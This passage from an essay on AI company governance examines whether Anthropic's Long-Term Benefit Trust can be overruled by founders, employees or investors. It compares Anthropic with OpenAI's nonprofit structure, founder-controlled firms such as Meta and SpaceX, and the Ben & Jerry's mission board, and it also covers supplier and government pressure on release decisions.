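If the directors elected by the trust block a release that the founders want, the founders can't get around them by replacing the other directors, because the trust's directors hold a majority when all the trust's seats are filled. The founders also can't abolish the Class T share through a shareholder vote alone. Under Delaware law, the board must propose any change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares normally gets its own vote on a change that would harm its rights. When loops examined the certificate in early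 October, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes.

The trust can't rewrite the certificate alone either. Its directors could propose a change, but the founders could vote it down.

However, Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving the founders another way to overrule the trust, by acting together with the employees. This fits what is known about the Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to use the employees' votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections.

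Requiring two groups to agree is better than letting the founders alone overrule the trust. But both groups are insiders, and most of their members probably own ordinary shares too, so a safety decision that cost the company a lot of money would give the founders and the employees the same reason to overrule the trust. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a safety delay that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would have cost each founder about $200 million.

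The employees' votes would be a stronger check if they were secret. In 2023 OpenAI's staff knew which colleagues hadn't signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Anthropic's employees might feel similar pressure if their chief executive asked them to help overrule the trust. The votes do at least stay out of competitors' reach. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an employee who goes to work for a rival loses the Class E shares.

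### Whether the trust is powerless

Long before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic hadn't published. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a few big investors held enough votes to do that, the trustees could act only as long as those investors approved.

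According to the post, the trust agreement allowed the company, as well as groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, to take the trustees to court to enforce it. The agreement did not give this right to members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit.

The filing addresses much of this criticism. It confirms that the trust can remove the directors it elects, and Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits. Amazon and Google hold mainly nonvoting shares, and no combination of public shareholders can outvote the founders on general matters. The critics were right that others can overrule the trust, but the founders and employees, rather than outside investors, are now best placed to do so.

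The trust also has less power than some reports suggested. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article from the week before the filing, described the trust as able to block important decisions. But the Class T share carries no vote on general shareholder matters, and according to Popular AI, the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. So to stop a release, the trustees would have to rely mainly on the directors they elect, and replace any who refused.

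No document can show whether the trustees would do this. The same post warned, citing OpenAI, that real power in an AI company may differ from formal power. The trust has appointed several directors but has never publicly removed one or opposed the founders.

### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The nonprofit has a separate right to appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time, so its control doesn't depend on its 26% stake.

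The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and they used that leverage to set conditions. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety issues. Delaware's attorney general also announced that, within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

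Two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board can investigate and object, but on a board of eight they can't outvote the rest. Of the bodies described here, the nonprofit has the clearest legal power to overrule the company's board, but in December 2025 seven of its eight directors sat on both boards. The power would have been much more useful if most of the nonprofit's directors had been required to stay off the company's board.

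The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the nonprofit $13 billion it could have spent on health or scientific research. Its directors might sincerely believe that this spending serves the mission better than a delay would. Anthropic's trust owns no shares with a claim on profits, so it doesn't face this conflict.

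Only the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit can elect its directors. If they neglected the mission, an attorney general could sue, but a lawsuit takes months or years, while a release decision takes weeks. The attorneys general also had the most influence while OpenAI needed them not to object. The advance notice may be their best remaining tool because it lets them intervene before a change takes effect.

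### Founders who can outvote everyone

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the founders' power comes from shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9.1% of the shares to have a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026.

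Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's votes, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed about whether to replace Alphabet's directors, the other shareholders would decide. This check is weak because it works only if the two founders disagree, but Meta and SpaceX lack even this check.

| Company | Who can replace most of the directors | Do they gain if the company's value rises? | Who could stop them |
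|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The LTBT | No | The founders and employees together |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit does | An attorney general, through the courts |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Yes | Either founder, by siding with the other shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Yes | No other shareholder |
| SpaceX | Musk | Yes | No other shareholder |

Outside directors can still win a vote at a company with a controlling founder. Meta's directors could vote to delay a model against Zuckerberg's wishes, and the decision would be valid. But he could then replace them, and since they know this, they may never hold the vote.

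A 2018 dispute at the broadcaster CBS shows how a controlling shareholder can try to overrule the board. The directors wanted to issue new voting shares to all shareholders, which would have ended the control of National Amusements, the Redstone family's company. National Amusements responded by changing the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to support such a step. The directors voted 11–3 for the plan, but that was only 79%. The two sides settled before the court ruled on whether the new bylaw was valid, and CBS dropped the plan.

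A similar change could weaken Anthropic's trust. Delaware law lets shareholders amend a company's bylaws, and bylaws can require more than a simple majority of directors to approve a decision. If the founders used their 50.1% to require five votes out of seven for certain decisions, the trust's four directors could no longer make those decisions alone. Anthropic can prevent this in its certificate of incorporation or in the founders' agreement.

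Founder control can also help safety, because a founder who wants to hold back a profitable model doesn't have to persuade investors. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, makes a similar argument about business. Alphabet's founders used their votes to protect investments that took a decade to pay off, but other founders have used theirs to protect failure.

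Lichtenberg cites figures collected by the finance professor Jay Ritter that favour founder control. Technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with a very promising company can demand extra votes more easily, so the votes may not have caused the returns. The figures also leave out harm to anyone except shareholders. The effect of founder control on safety depends almost entirely on the founder, whose views can change.

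### Suppliers and governments

AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and their suppliers often provide money too. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, against revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it releases a model on time. If a delay had cut that quarter's revenue by a tenth and costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have risen from about $0.6 billion to about $2.3 billion.

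Some of the financing also depends on growth. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the rent on its chips, at 9% interest, or 13% during a "breach period" under the contract. Neither supplier needs a board seat to affect a safety decision, because the directors can see that a long pause might put the next payment at risk.

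Going public made Anthropic less dependent on these terms. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion, after fees and expenses, from the offering and a concurrent private sale of shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the conditional financing it still offered fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Anthropic got half of that money without conditions. With this much cash, it could afford to delay a release for a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder, since its computing commitments are nearly eight times that $117 billion.

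Governments can also punish a company for a decision they dislike. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that Claude wouldn't be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the dispute had drawn attention to Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation, which might lead some investors to value its shares less.

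Courts have disagreed about the designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Nobody removed a director or forced Anthropic to drop its conditions, but any AI company's board now knows that limiting how a government uses its models can be expensive.

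Governments can overrule a board's decision to release a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. This gives the public some protection when a board wrongly approves a release, as long as the harm is reversible and regulators notice it in time.

### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who choose themselves

Legal scholars have compared OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and warned against letting a mission's guardians appoint themselves. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board responsibility for the company's social mission. Most of its members chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

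In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its parent company, Unilever, disagreed and sold the Israeli business in 2022 to a local company that kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, a judge refused to block the sale while the case went on, and the two sides settled. In December 2025 Magnum, the ice cream company that Unilever had spun off, introduced a nine-year limit on board members' terms, which made the board's chair ineligible to stay.

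The board had a contract that protected the mission, but its parent controlled the money, the staff and the assets. This is a warning for bodies such as OpenAI's SSC, which depends on the company for its staff and information. It applies less to Anthropic's trust, whose directors sit on the company's main board and can dismiss the chief executive if they have the votes.

The scholars' warning about self-appointment applies more strongly to Anthropic than to Ben & Jerry's. A mission such as benefiting humanity can support many different decisions, so the people who guard it largely decide what it means. If they also choose their successors, nobody outside the group can correct them when they are wrong. Customers who disliked Ben & Jerry's politics could buy another brand, but people harmed by an AI model may never have used it, so switching products would not protect them.

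KSL reports that the filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders may be right, but they are judging themselves, and the public cannot overrule them. The trustees partly solve this problem because they have no shares and the founders can't remove them on their own, but the trustees also choose their own successors.

Ben & Jerry's is only one case, and its mission board lost, so it is better evidence of how an owner can wear down such a board than of what happens when the board wins but is wrong.

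### Why some protection from investors is necessary

People usually reply to these warnings that a board can't make a costly safety decision if investors can easily remove it. If an investor owned 2% of a $1.5 trillion company and the board's decision to delay a model lowered the share price by 1%, the investor would lose $300 million. In 2017 an activist investor's fight for a seat on Procter & Gamble's board reportedly cost the two sides a total of about $60 million. Even a small chance of reversing the delay could justify spending that much, and the directors would know this when they voted.

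Even if most shareholders care about safety, that does little to prevent a takeover by a buyer who doesn't. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales showed in 2017 that a takeover can make a company less ethical even when its shareholders would prefer it to stay as it is. Suppose a careful AI company's shares are worth $100, and a buyer who plans to drop its safety rules offers $110. Anyone who refuses to sell will be left with shares worth $105 if the takeover succeeds. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would give up $20,000 to keep the safety rules, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is therefore worth about $2 to her in expected safety but would cost her $5,000 if the takeover succeeded, so she and everyone else in her position sell.

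The Class F share prevents such a takeover at Anthropic for as long as the share exists, because the buyer would get at most 49.9% of the general vote. After that, the Class T share prevents it, because the trust would still elect most of the directors. Shareholders at an ordinary company have no such protection if other shareholders decide to sell.

There is a good argument for protecting the board from investors, but it doesn't show that the people who control the board should choose themselves, or that nobody should be able to remove them. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. One answer is to make removal possible but slow. If overruling Anthropic's trust took two votes held six months apart, the founders and employees could still replace trustees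 who neglected their work, but they couldn't threaten an immediate vote to force through next week's release.

A slow process would also protect trustees whose directors were about to release a dangerous model. A company could avoid this by delaying only attempts to reverse a decision to hold a model back, and letting the founders or an outside regulator block a release at once. It would release some safe models later than it should, but this is usually less harmful than releasing a dangerous one.
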